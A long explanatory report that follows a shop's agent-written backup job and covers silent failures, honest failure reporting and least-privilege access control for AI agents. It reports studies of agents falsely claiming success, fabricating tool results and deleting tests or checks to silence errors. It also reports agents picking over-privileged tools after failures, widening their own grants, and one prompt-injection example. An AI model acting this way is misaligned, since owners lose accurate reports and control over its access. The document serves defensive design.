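Asking for error handling may not be enough to get it. *BashCoder-R1* (2026) describes a model-written script that restarts a media service. The prompt asked for error handling, but the script had none for the command that stops the service. This is only one example, but a larger study found a similar gap in logging. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, examined 4,550 agent-written changes in 81 projects. Agents did not comply with 67% of the explicit requests to add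 or improve logging. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to logs, usually without mentioning the problem in a review.

A more careful process can produce better results. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten standard Linux programs, including `grep` and `make`. The agents first turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, and a person resolved the points that the manual left open. The researchers then fed random and deliberately altered input to the new programs and to the human-written originals.

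The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the originals, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but hung more often, for example in endless loops, so a time limit is a sensible default for a program written by an agent. These results may not apply to the shop's agent, which had only one sentence to work from, because standard Linux programs have unusually good manuals.

### When an agent reports on its own job

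The nightly job may be an agent that follows a stored prompt, runs the export and upload as tools, and then sends a message to finance. That message is part of the failure path, and it can be wrong even if the tools behaved correctly.

Whether a tool signals its failure makes a large difference to how honestly a model reports it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, for values it could get only from a tool, then made the tool return nothing usable. When the tool returned an error status, the model never misreported the result under the researchers' standard prompt. When the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest, meaning that the model gave a value it did not have or a false reason for withholding one. When the tool returned "ok" with an empty result, the case closest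 to the shop's empty file, 8.1% were dishonest.

Across all failure types, 14.10% of answers were dishonest. The rate fell to 0.87% when Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. They also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

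Even when an error is visible, a model may not report it honestly. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call and a user's request that depended on it. With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the more recent models tested, did so in 34.0%.

The requests probably explain the difference from the first study. False claims were close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent, at least in the three models for which Zhu and colleagues give this breakdown. They rose to 85.0% when the user forced a choice between answers, and were also common when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. A stored prompt could unintentionally create similar pressure. For example, "Send finance the nightly confirmation that the backup succeeded" does not allow for a failure, whereas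 "report whether the backup succeeded" does.

Requiring models to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut false claims of success to 0.8%. The test included only failures, so it doesn't show whether the format also leads models to report false problems when a job succeeds. For the backup, the evidence field could hold the number of rows in the file when it is read back from the store.

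Agents also falsely claim success in longer tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents had to change records such as flight bookings. In the airline and retail settings, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of the conversations in which it had failed. In a telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. The settings also differ in other ways, so the independent check may not explain the whole gap.

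A second AI model reading the transcript was a poor substitute for checking the records. No AI judge that Advani tried scored above 0.65 on these conversations, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof.

Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu documented 22 silent failures in a system in real use that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and that Claude helped write. In one, a weekly review job's call to a language model failed. For weeks, the job sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded in its status file that the model had run. In another, a logging function wrote error messages into the data stream. The next model treated the error messages as news and sent the user an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

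In the longest silent failure, macOS denied scheduled jobs access to an external drive, so backups to it failed for 60 days. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal.

People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the system sent them, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. That share is inflated because the collection excludes problems that tests caught in time. All the cases come from one system, and its owner and AI assistant classified them without outside reviewers. The cases show how such failures happen, but not how common they are or whether an agent or a person wrote the faulty code.

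### When the alarm itself fails

An alarm can fail at the same time as the system it monitors. Google published its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down its status service. Some customers lost their own monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud. In Wu's system, the message gateway was down for nine hours while three alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours held back the alerts, a second program only wrote a warning to its log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

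Wu concluded that an alert must not depend on the thing whose failure it reports. The shop's monitoring service should therefore reach the owner by phone, for example, and not through the shop's own mail server. The monitoring service can fail too, as can any monitor added to watch it, so a regular drill is more useful. Once a month, the owner can run the export on an empty test database, with a test location for the upload, and see whether the alert arrives. When Wu began breaking things on purpose to test new checks, one trial revealed 67 existing checks that had passed every time for months without running any code.

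Drills help less if an agent later removes the check. Suppose the shop has a few days without sales, finance complains about false alarms, and the owner tells the agent to "make the error go away". The agent could solve the problem by comparing the file with the number of orders in the database. It could also delete the size check, or add `|| true` after it, which turns any failure into a success. All three changes stop the emails. But after either of the last two, an empty file passes and the script reaches its final line and sends the success signal, so the missing-success alert doesn't fire either.

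Indirect evidence suggests that agents sometimes take shortcuts. Dipongkor and colleagues studied Java changes in which agents edited tests without increasing coverage of their new code, excluding changes that existing tests already covered fully. In the remaining changes, the agents deleted 82 tests and added 31, though some of the deleted tests may have been obsolete. A well-meant repair can also do damage. In Wu's system, a helper meant to retry failed steps returned its exit status in a way that stopped twenty strict scripts partway through, without an alert.

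An instruction never to remove checks is worth including, but the results on logging requests suggest that it will not always work. A stronger safeguard is to move the success signal from the backup script to a second job that the agent cannot edit. After the backup, this job would open the newest file in the store, compare its rows with the shop's orders for that date, and send the signal only if they match. It needs permission to read the store and the orders, but not to change either.

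## Access grants: what a job needs, what it is given and what it uses

The backup job needs even less storage access than the checking job that reads its results, but the agent allowed the backup job every storage action on `orders-*`.

### The parts of a grant

A grant specifies who can take which action on which resource, and under what condition. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as one operation on one resource, and a grant as a decision that confers one or more permissions. A single line with a wildcard, such as the asterisk in `orders-*`, can confer hundreds of permissions.

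Suppose three of the shop's stores match that pattern. `orders-live` holds the files of the order database, `orders-backup` receives the nightly copies, and `orders-invoices` holds customers' invoices. The export logs in to the database with a password, so the job needs no storage access to `orders-live`. It only needs to write one file a night to `orders-backup`.

| Part | The agent's grant | A narrow grant |
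|---|---|---|
| Who | `nightly-backup` | `nightly-backup` |
| Action | `storage:*` | `storage:PutFile` |
| Resource | `orders-*` | `orders-backup/orders-*.csv` |
| Condition | none | the request comes from the backup server |

Both grants pass the January test. The agent's version also lets the job:

- delete `orders-live`, and the shop's current orders with it
- delete every earlier backup
- read the invoices or make them public
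- change who else may open any of the three stores

The script does none of this, but a faulty edit could make it do so, and anyone who stole the job's credentials could do it too. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) links a breach at the bank Capital One that exposed more than 700 storage areas to a grant that covered every resource.

A wildcard grant can also come to cover more resources without anyone editing it. If the shop later creates a store called `orders-refunds`, the backup job will already have permission to delete it. Ready-made policies carry a similar risk because the cloud provider can change them. In December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy for its support staff, who should have been able to see only descriptions of the files.

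Even the narrow grant allows slightly more than each run needs. A run needs to write only one file, but the same grant serves every night, so it covers the file names for all dates. A faulty run could overwrite last month's backup. The owner can limit the damage by having the store keep old versions of each file.

### Needed, granted and used

N is the set of permissions a job needs, G is the set it is granted, and U is the set it has used so far. The excess, G − N, contains the permissions the job has but does not need, and the shortfall, N − G, contains those it needs but lacks.

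Yeboah-Duako and Datta count 106 actions in S3, AWS's storage service. If the shop's storage system also has 106 actions, and each applies to all three stores, G contains 318 permissions. N contains one of them, so the excess is 317 and there is no shortfall.

The grant lists what a job is given (G) and the access log records what it uses (U), but no file lists what it needs (N). Removing permissions that have gone unused for some months can therefore remove ones the job needs, if parts of it rarely run. Suppose the owner uses the backup job's account every January to check that a backup can be restored. N then includes reading from `orders-backup`. By autumn, the log contains months of writes and no reads, so a tool that removes unused permissions would remove read access. The owner would find out in January or, worse, on the day the live orders were lost. Xu and colleagues found that recovery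 settings are already prone to errors that stay hidden. It is safer to give the restore its own account and grant, which a person switches on when needed.

U cannot be used to find needed permissions that are missing from the grant either, because a job never uses a permission it lacks. U can also include permissions outside N. If an agent running the backup opens a few invoices that the backup doesn't require, the log records those reads, and a tool that builds a new grant from the log will allow them.

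In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) propose a measure of how far an agent's actions exceed what its task needs. They rate each action from 0 to 1 on six scales: writing, running code, reaching outside systems, reading sensitive data, breadth of effect and persistence. For each scale, they compare z, the highest value in the run, with z_req, the level that suffices for the task. The excess is max(z − z_req, 0). If a task requires a writing level of 0.3 and the highest value in the run is 0.8, the excess is 0.5. Low values on one scale do not offset high ones on another. Blocked attempts also count, since they show what the agent tried to do.

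For a program with fixed steps, the code is a better guide to N than the log. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's tool PrivLess finds each call that a program makes to a cloud service, including calls in rarely used branches. It then traces which table or store the call refers to and looks up the permission it requires. The method is not exact, because some resource names exist only while the program runs. PrivLess also assumes that the developer's grant is sufficient, so it cannot find missing permissions.

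An agent that follows a stored prompt has no such code, and its N changes with each task. In an example from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

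*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that working task by task can be an advantage when setting an agent's permissions. Companies give people access by role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software could work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The software would have to predict from the request which permissions the task needs, which Christodorescu and colleagues list as an open problem.

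### Grants in practice

People also grant too much. Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran PrivLess on 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs short functions on demand, and found excess permissions in 47.7% of them. The median application had 9 permissions and the median need was 1. The averages were 683 and 2.4, because a few wildcards grant a very large number of permissions. Wildcards appeared in the actions of 23.3% of the applications and in the resources of 79.8%. In 18.8%, the excess included permissions that an attacker could use to gain further access.

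Sharing one grant among several functions is a common cause of excess permissions. In 88.6% of the applications, all functions had the same policy. One task-management program had five functions and six permissions. Each function needed only one permission, so with a shared policy, the function that lists tasks could also delete them. The shop would make the same mistake if the backup job and the checking job shared an account.

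Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite two older figures that appear often in this debate. Koishybayev and colleagues reported in 2022 that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs attached to a software project, had more access than they needed. In a 2023 announcement of new features for its own identity product, Microsoft reported that identities in the cloud systems it analysed used only 1% of their permissions. The first figure includes workflows with any excess access, however small. The second compares permissions used with permissions granted, so the unused 99% includes permissions for rare but necessary tasks such as a yearly restore.

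None of these figures is a clean baseline for human work. Yeboah-Duako and Datta collected their applications in October 2025, when many developers already used AI tools, so models may have written some of the policies. Still, the two older figures show that excess access was common before agents wrote configuration.

In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched more than 196,000 active GitHub projects and examined 9,265 current workflows that include a coding agent. Each workflow run receives a temporary credential, called a token, and the workflow file can declare what the token permits. Among workflows that start when someone opens an issue or writes a comment, 85% restricted who could trigger them, but only 19% declared the token's permissions.

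Scheduled and manually started workflows showed the opposite pattern: they more often declared permissions and less often restricted who could start them. The 19% figure therefore does not apply to scheduled jobs such as the backup. The difference makes some sense, since outsiders cannot trigger a job that runs on a schedule. A declaration is also only a rough sign of narrow access, because a workflow can declare very broad permissions, and one that declares nothing receives the project's default, which may be narrow.

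### Why repair tends to widen a grant

Trial and error may push grants wider still. Suppose an agent writes a grant, runs the job and gets an "access denied" error. It adds some access and tries again, repeating this until the job runs. Excess access causes no error and no step in the loop removes it, so the agent stops at the first G that contains N, whatever else that G contains.

If the agent in this loop started with no permissions and added exactly the refused one each time, it would end with only the permissions that the run used. It ends with excess permissions when it adds more than it needs or guesses wrong and leaves the unneeded permission in place. After a refused upload, for example, an agent could add `storage:PutFile` for one store, or it could add `storage:*` to avoid any further errors. It might also add permission to list stores first, find that the upload still fails, then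 add permission to write and keep both.

Too little access produces an immediate error only if the test runs the step that needs the access. The January test does not restore a backup, so it would not reveal a missing read permission. Programs can also hide a refusal, as happened with the backup drive in Wu's system. The agent therefore stops when the access it has been given (G) covers the tested part of what the job needs (N). The finished grant can still lack access the job needs, even if it also includes access the job does not need.

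Too much access produces no error in ordinary tests, which check only that the job works. The owner can detect it by adding a test that expects a refusal. For example, the owner could create a store called `orders-decoy` containing one worthless file and have the job's account try to delete the file. The agent's grant allows the deletion, so the test fails and the agent has a reason to narrow the grant. A formal check that a new policy allows no more than the old one can give a similar warning.

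The loop also needs a step that removes access, and some systems have one. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts permissions along with other settings. It can request more access, but only within a set defined by someone outside the agent, and it can reduce access when evidence from the task allows. The evaluation does not show how much safety this adds, because a shared enforcement layer blocked forbidden actions for all the agents compared. Grants that expire are a simpler way to remove access.

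### What agents do after a failure

The argument also assumes that an agent responds to an error by seeking more access. Several experiments test this, but in all of them the agent chooses among tools rather than editing a grant.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had limited privileges, and three had more than the task needed. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the employee database, bypassing the usual checks. The limited tools at first returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

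Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three limited ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 33.3% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures seemed to prompt these choices. GPT-5.2 made 53 over-privileged choices, 5 before trying any limited tool, 13 after trying one and 35 after trying two.

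In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the tasks with eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* To test the effect of failures more directly, they gave three small models a version in which no tool failed.

| Model | Used a powerful tool, no failures | Used one too early, with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 56.6% |
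| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The two Qwen models fit the argument well. They rarely took more access than they needed until a tool call failed. They then did so in most tasks, even though a second call to the same limited tool would have worked. Llama does not fit the argument, because after an error it often called tools that did not exist.

In most tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately not used the powerful tools. This avoided excess access, but Claude completed only 19.9% of the tasks. If there were a brief network fault one night, an agent that behaved this way would send finance an honest report but leave the shop without a backup.

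The measure that both studies use can understate the problem because it does not count calls to a powerful tool made after the model has tried each limited tool once, even though a retry would have succeeded. In the rerun, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on this measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of the tasks.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues then labelled each tool's description with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, this halved the rate of early over-privileged choices, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Mostly, though, the model only delayed the choice, trying all three limited tools before using a powerful one. An instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level worked better. With both the label and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Both are easy to add to a scheduled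 agent's prompt and tool list, but even with the best combination, five of the eight models safely completed less than a third of the tasks.

General safety training does not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Harmful behaviour dropped sharply in both, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

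Training a model specifically to avoid excess access works better. Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks with a penalty for excess access. On 500 new tasks, runs that succeeded but used excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and runs that were both successful and safe rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. These results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the other two reached about 86%, compared with 97.63% for the best. The test tasks also followed the same conventions as the training tasks, so real jobs may be harder.

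Most of these models are no longer the newest, but *FORTIS* (2026) covers later ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It tests whether a model picks the least powerful skill that suffices for a task and then stays within it. The models see ordinary documentation without privilege labels. According to Tu and Tu's summary, the ten models took substantially more access than the tasks required, and made more errors when a request was incomplete or stressed convenience. The shop owner's one-sentence request is incomplete.

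The experiments show that some models respond to failure by taking more access than they need, but they don't measure how often an agent widens a written grant. Widening a grant might be more serious, because a powerful tool call happens once, while a wide grant remains available on every later run.

### Policies that models write

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) introduces AuthBench, a set of 120 command-line tasks. A model reads each task, looks at the environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions in advance, and programs check whether the task still works under the policy and whether an attack succeeds.

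Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed and, in the same policy, granted others that it did not use or that exposed sensitive files. More reasoning did not help. It made each model more consistent in its own type of mistake, so one kept granting too much access and another too little.

This weakens the idea that software can compute N from the text of a task, at least if a model does it in one step. Dividing the work gave better results in AuthBench. The model first simulates the task from start to finish and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether each entry has a basis in the task and whether it is sensitive. The first pass is meant to remove the shortfall and the second the excess. This reduced successful attacks on every model tested. On models that tended to be too strict, it also raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%. An agent could do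 the same for the backup, and in the second pass it would have a reason to question `storage:*`.

It is less clear whether models grant broader access than people do. Sherman, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared model-written policies with developer-written ones for the kind of program that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied, in *Evaluating Automated IAM Policy Generation for Serverless Cloud Applications*. In the abstract, Sherman reports trade-offs between security and working software, but not whether the models or the developers granted more access.

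An older test suggests that asking a model to check a grant is not a dependable safeguard. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) included 19 short scripts that gave administrator rights by default. GPT-4o detected the problem in 12 of them when asked for a general security review, but in only 7 when given detailed instructions. The sample is tiny and the model is out of date, but the result is a reason not to assume that more detailed instructions find more problems.

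Vatsal Gupta, an independent researcher and a senior security engineer at Apple, has described five recurring mistakes in model-written policies, according to SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*. In the shop, they could look like this:

| Mistake | What the owner asks for | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | Support staff may read orders from their own region | They can read orders from every region |
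| Lost denial | Nobody but the owner may delete backups | The owner can delete backups, but the rule stops nobody else |
| Invented attribute | Nobody may change a closed order | The rule tests a field, `is_closed`, that the order records do not have |
| Dropped time limit | The accountant may read invoices until 30 April | The accountant can read them indefinitely |
| Wrong action | Nobody may delete invoices | Nobody can edit invoices, but deletion remains possible |

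All five rules can be well formed, so a syntax check may accept them. Gupta gives no rates, so the list can guide a reviewer but doesn't show how often models make such errors.

Losing a deny rule can be harmless for months. Policy languages such as Cedar refuse any request that no rule allows, so without other grants only the owner could delete backups. But the agent's grant for `orders-*` allows the backup job to delete them. The lost rule would have overridden that grant and blocked the deletion. Someone who reviewed either rule alone could easily miss this.

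A rule that refers to an invented attribute can result in too much access or too little. If the system skips rules it cannot evaluate, a permission that depends on a missing field never applies, and someone soon complains about being locked out. A prohibition that depends on a missing field is skipped too, so users can still change closed orders, for example, and nobody has a reason to complain.

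## Agents that set their own access

Self-granting is when an agent writes or widens its own access rules or those of the jobs it creates. In the shop, the agent did this when it wrote `storage:*` for the backup job and applied the rule itself.

Suppose the storage service refuses the backup job's upload and an agent investigates. The agent could upload the file with an administrator's password that it holds for another task, which may be a misuse of access it already had. It could ask the owner to let the job write to the store, which leaves the decision with the owner. Self-granting covers only the third option, in which the agent adds the permission to the job's grant itself.

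### Why a correct grant is not enough

Suppose the agent writes the narrow grant instead, with only the permission the backup needs. A reviewer who reads the file will find no excess access. But if the agent can still edit the grant, it could add one line that lets it delete the live orders.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa use "effective authority" to mean everything an agent can cause a system to do, directly or through a credential or tool it can access. By this definition, an agent that can change its own permissions already has any authority it could grant itself.

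When an agent sets its own access, the AI model also becomes part of the access control. Christodorescu and colleagues note that security normally depends on components that behave predictably, whereas a model that correctly refuses access 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. An instruction such as "never widen your own access" has the same weakness because the model may not always follow it. They also describe real attacks on agents, some of which violated the principle of tamper resistance, which requires that the components enforcing a limit be protected from whatever they limit.

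New jobs need new grants. AWS gives the example of a data job that needs a role, an identity with its own permissions, before it can write to storage. Central teams often used to create such roles for developers. If the shop's owner forbade agents to write grants, an agent setting up a job would have to wait for such a team or for the owner.

### The subset rule

A less drastic solution is to let the agent pass on access but not increase it. If A is the set of permissions held by whoever writes a grant, and G is the set in the grant, the subset rule accepts the grant only if G ⊆ A, meaning that every permission in G is also in A. The same rule applies if the account that receives the grant can write grants too, so nobody in a chain of grants can receive a permission that the first writer lacked.

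Kubernetes enforces this rule for both roles and bindings, according to its *Using RBAC Authorization*. A role is a list of permissions, and a binding gives a role to a person or account. To create or change a role, an account must already hold every permission in it, with at least the same reach, so someone with access to only one namespace cannot write a role for the whole system. To create or change a binding, an account must likewise hold every permission in the role being given. Without this second check, an agent could bind itself to an existing administrator role. When an account tries to exceed its own access, the error message includes "attempting to grant RBAC permissions not currently held", as an example from Gcore shows.

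Suppose the shop's storage followed this rule and the agent could only write to `orders-backup`. The system would refuse the agent's grant of `storage:*` on `orders-*` and accept the narrow one. But it would also refuse a grant for the checking job, which has to read the store, because the agent can't read it. Under this rule, an agent that creates many kinds of job must hold every permission that any of them needs, which gives the owner a reason to widen the agent's own access.

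Kubernetes has two exceptions to its rule that users can't grant permissions they lack. The `escalate` permission lets its holder write any permission into a role, and the `bind` permission lets its holder assign roles whose permissions it lacks. In an example from the documentation, a user may grant others the administrator role in one namespace. Nothing in the example stops the user from granting the role to themselves, so an agent with the same exception could do so too.

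The rule also applies only to written grants. An agent with the standard `edit` role in Kubernetes cannot view or change roles, but it could start a scheduled job under a more powerful service account without writing a grant. The owner can prevent this by keeping powerful accounts out of any namespace where the agent can create jobs.

### Permissions boundaries

In AWS, a permissions boundary is a policy that grants nothing by itself but sets the most an account can do, whatever its other policies allow. If P is the set of permissions those other policies grant and B is the set the boundary allows, the account can use only P ∩ B, the permissions in both.

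AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives an example. María, an administrator, wants Zhang to create user accounts, but no new user may read the company's logs or manage other accounts. She writes these limits into a permissions boundary and lets Zhang create users only if he attaches it. On his first attempt he forgets, and AWS refuses to create the user. On his second he attaches it and gives the new user, Nikhil, a policy with full control over accounts. Nikhil can change his own password but still can't create users, because the boundary does not allow it. María also denies Zhang the right to edit the boundary or remove it from anyone, since he could otherwise lift the limits himself.

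Boundaries work for roles as well as users, so the shop's owner could require one on every role the agent creates. That boundary might allow reading and writing in `orders-backup`, which would cover the backup, the checking job and a restore. The table compares this boundary with the subset rule, again assuming that the agent can only write to `orders-backup`.

| Grant the agent writes | Under the subset rule | Under the boundary |
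|---|---|---|
| Every action on `orders-*` | Refused | Accepted, but only reading and writing in `orders-backup` work |
| Write to `orders-backup` | Accepted | Accepted |
| Read `orders-backup` | Refused | Accepted |
| Delete old backups | Refused | Accepted, but every deletion fails |

The boundary would cut the agent's original grant from 318 usable permissions to two, one more than the backup needs. But AWS accepts a grant that exceeds the boundary, and the error appears only when the job tries to use a permission the boundary blocks. If the owner had left read access out of the boundary, a grant for the yearly restore would look correct until the restore failed in January.

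A boundary lets people grant access that they lack themselves, so it does not follow the subset rule. Zhang cannot use AWS's storage service, but he can create a user who can. AWS notes that María is in effect trusting Zhang with that storage. Likewise, if an agent can create a role and run a job under it, the owner should treat the agent as having all the access the boundary allows.

Leaving an action out of a boundary does not always block it either. AWS also lets owners attach rules to a resource, such as a data store or a stored password, and these rules can sometimes grant an action that the boundary omits. In AWS's example, a rule attached to a stored secret lets Nikhil read it, but an explicit prohibition in the boundary would stop him. The shop's boundary should therefore explicitly deny deletion and any action on `orders-live`.

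### Broad access handed on in full

Neither mechanism compares a grant with what the job needs. If the owner runs the agent under an administrator's account, A contains all 318 storage permissions, so G may contain them all too. The agent's original grant then passes the subset rule, still with 317 excess permissions.

Handing the agent's access to the nightly job can increase the risk, even though nobody gains a permission. The owner may notice a strange command while working with the agent, but nobody is watching when the job runs. The subset rule is therefore only useful if the agent's own access is small. A boundary helps because the owner can make it narrower than the agent's access, but someone has to write it with the shop's jobs in mind, since a boundary that allows every storage action doesn't reduce the backup's grant.

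### Grants that outlive their reasons

A scheduled job can keep running after the session that created it has ended, its approval has expired, or the person who requested it has left their job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes several forms of this problem, including delayed work that outlasts its approval and agents that continue their part of a task after the agent that delegated it has changed the plan.

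Suppose the shop's bookkeeper, who asked for the backup, leaves. The owner closes the bookkeeper's account, but the backup job keeps its access because it runs as `nightly-backup`, which has its own grant. The subset rule does not help, because Kubernetes compares a role with its author's access only when the author writes the role, not when the author later loses access. AWS applies a boundary to every request, so narrowing the boundary restricts all the jobs under it immediately.

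An expiry date is the simplest remedy. If the grant ends on 31 December, someone has to decide before then whether the shop still needs the job. If nobody renews the grant, the backup fails on 1 January. The alert for a missing success signal should reveal the failure the next morning, though a reminder two weeks earlier would be better. Shorter expiry periods remove forgotten access sooner, but they interrupt useful jobs more often and produce more renewal requests, which people may come to approve without reading.

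If each agent has a named owner, those reminders can go to that person. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lets companies assign each agent a human sponsor. *Control 2.26*, a guide to governing agents in Entra, treats sponsors as ready for production use, although some of the tasks that automate sponsorship are still in preview. A company that uses sponsors also has to decide what happens when one leaves. Stopping the agent's jobs at once could halt the backup on the bookkeeper's last day. Passing them to a manager keeps the backup running, but the manager may not know what the job is for.

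The job can also receive access separately for each run. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite GitHub App tokens, which expire after an hour and can be limited to named repositories and permissions. Microsoft rechecks its access policies whenever an agent requests a token, usually because the last one has expired, so policy changes also take effect sooner when tokens are short-lived.

The backup's time limits add up to about 22 minutes, so a one-hour token would be long enough, but a yearly export that took 90 minutes would lose access partway through. Each run also depends on the service that issues tokens, so an outage there at 3:30 a.m. would mean no backup. Short-lived tokens don't remove every lasting grant, because a rule must still allow `nightly-backup` to receive a token each night. That rule needs an owner and an expiry date too.

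### Access that changes with the task

Three proposals from 2026 adjust an agent's access as its work changes. One of them, AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), checks whether the user has granted the permissions each action requires. Every application arranges its resources in a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and supplies a function that works out which permissions a call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains.

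For example, a user who grants permission to read June 2026 lets the agent look up free days in that month. AC4A blocks a request to read July, and it blocks a request to add an event on 29 June because the permission only covers reading. The same permissions apply whether the agent uses the calendar's programming interface or its web page, where AC4A hides the forbidden parts from the agent.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on booking a flight with Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. They deliberately triggered forbidden requests, which AC4A blocked. These tests show that the mechanism works in those cases, but they don't measure how often it would obstruct ordinary work or how much harm it would prevent. AC4A doesn't choose the permissions, and each one lasts until someone removes it.

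Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, addresses that last problem. The agent permanently holds a small baseline of access. It can temporarily get more, but only within an envelope that its owner has set, and a ceiling forbids dangerous combinations, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something outside in one session. Properties stay attached to the session after the access ends, so an agent cannot read private files, give up that access and then publish what it read.

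Every loan expires. The paper gives reading a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9, and limits a loan to 60 minutes divided by the weight. Writing therefore lasts at most 20 minutes, which would cover the backup's upload and its one retry. Borrowed access also uses up a budget that refills over time. The rate is

cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

where w is the weight of each borrowed permission and h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already assembled. With one of the three properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The ceiling refuses the third at any price. The agent can see these costs in advance and return access early. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws everything the agent has borrowed.

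In the paper's example, an agent repairs a faulty software build. It borrows read access first and write access only once it knows the cause, which uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. In a second example, a hidden instruction makes the agent collect private code. The budget limits it to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, and the ceiling stops it from publishing them.

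These figures come from a short simulation. The researchers chose its settings to make the behaviour visible, and they warn against treating it as an empirical result. Nobody has yet shown that agents would respond to the prices. The limits do not depend on the agent's cooperation, but they do require that every route to a resource passes through the system and that every tool has the right labels. They can also block legitimate work, because an agent that has read untrusted input and private code cannot move that code to a public project without a special exception. A hijacked agent could also deliberately use up the budget and block useful tasks.

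The third proposal is a commercial product, Dynamic Permissions, which Microsoft announced in October 2026 (Abdo, 2026, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*). It ties an agent's access to its assignment and the time needed to complete it, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026). An agent cannot receive access that its sponsoring employee lacks, which is the subset rule with the employee's access as the upper limit. Related controls assess the agent's behaviour as it works. If the risk rises, they can make its access to data read-only or require a person's approval.

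EconoTimes describes what these controls are meant to do but reports no tests of them. In November, when Dynamic Permissions was in preview, *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) described the catalogue, detection settings and separation-of-duties rules that go with it.

In all three proposals, the system that adjusts access is itself configuration and can be wrong. In AC4A, a calendar's function might report that a call needs only January when the call also reads half of February, and AC4A would then let the agent read the extra weeks. In elastic least privilege, a tool wrongly labelled as having no outside channel could complete the forbidden combination. Microsoft warns that if a company enables agents in Entra without a policy that blocks unapproved access, every token request from an agent succeeds by default.

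Such systems can still be useful despite this objection, because a company can write one set of central rules, test it carefully and prevent agents from changing it. That is harder to do with a separate grant for each of a thousand jobs. But a mistake in the central rules affects all the agents at once. If an agent writes the labels or the functions, it is again setting its own access, though less visibly.

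### An agent that fixes "permission denied" errors

Suppose the owner gives an agent the standing instruction: "When a nightly job reports 'permission denied', fix it." Changing grants is now the agent's assigned work, so the owner can't simply forbid it.

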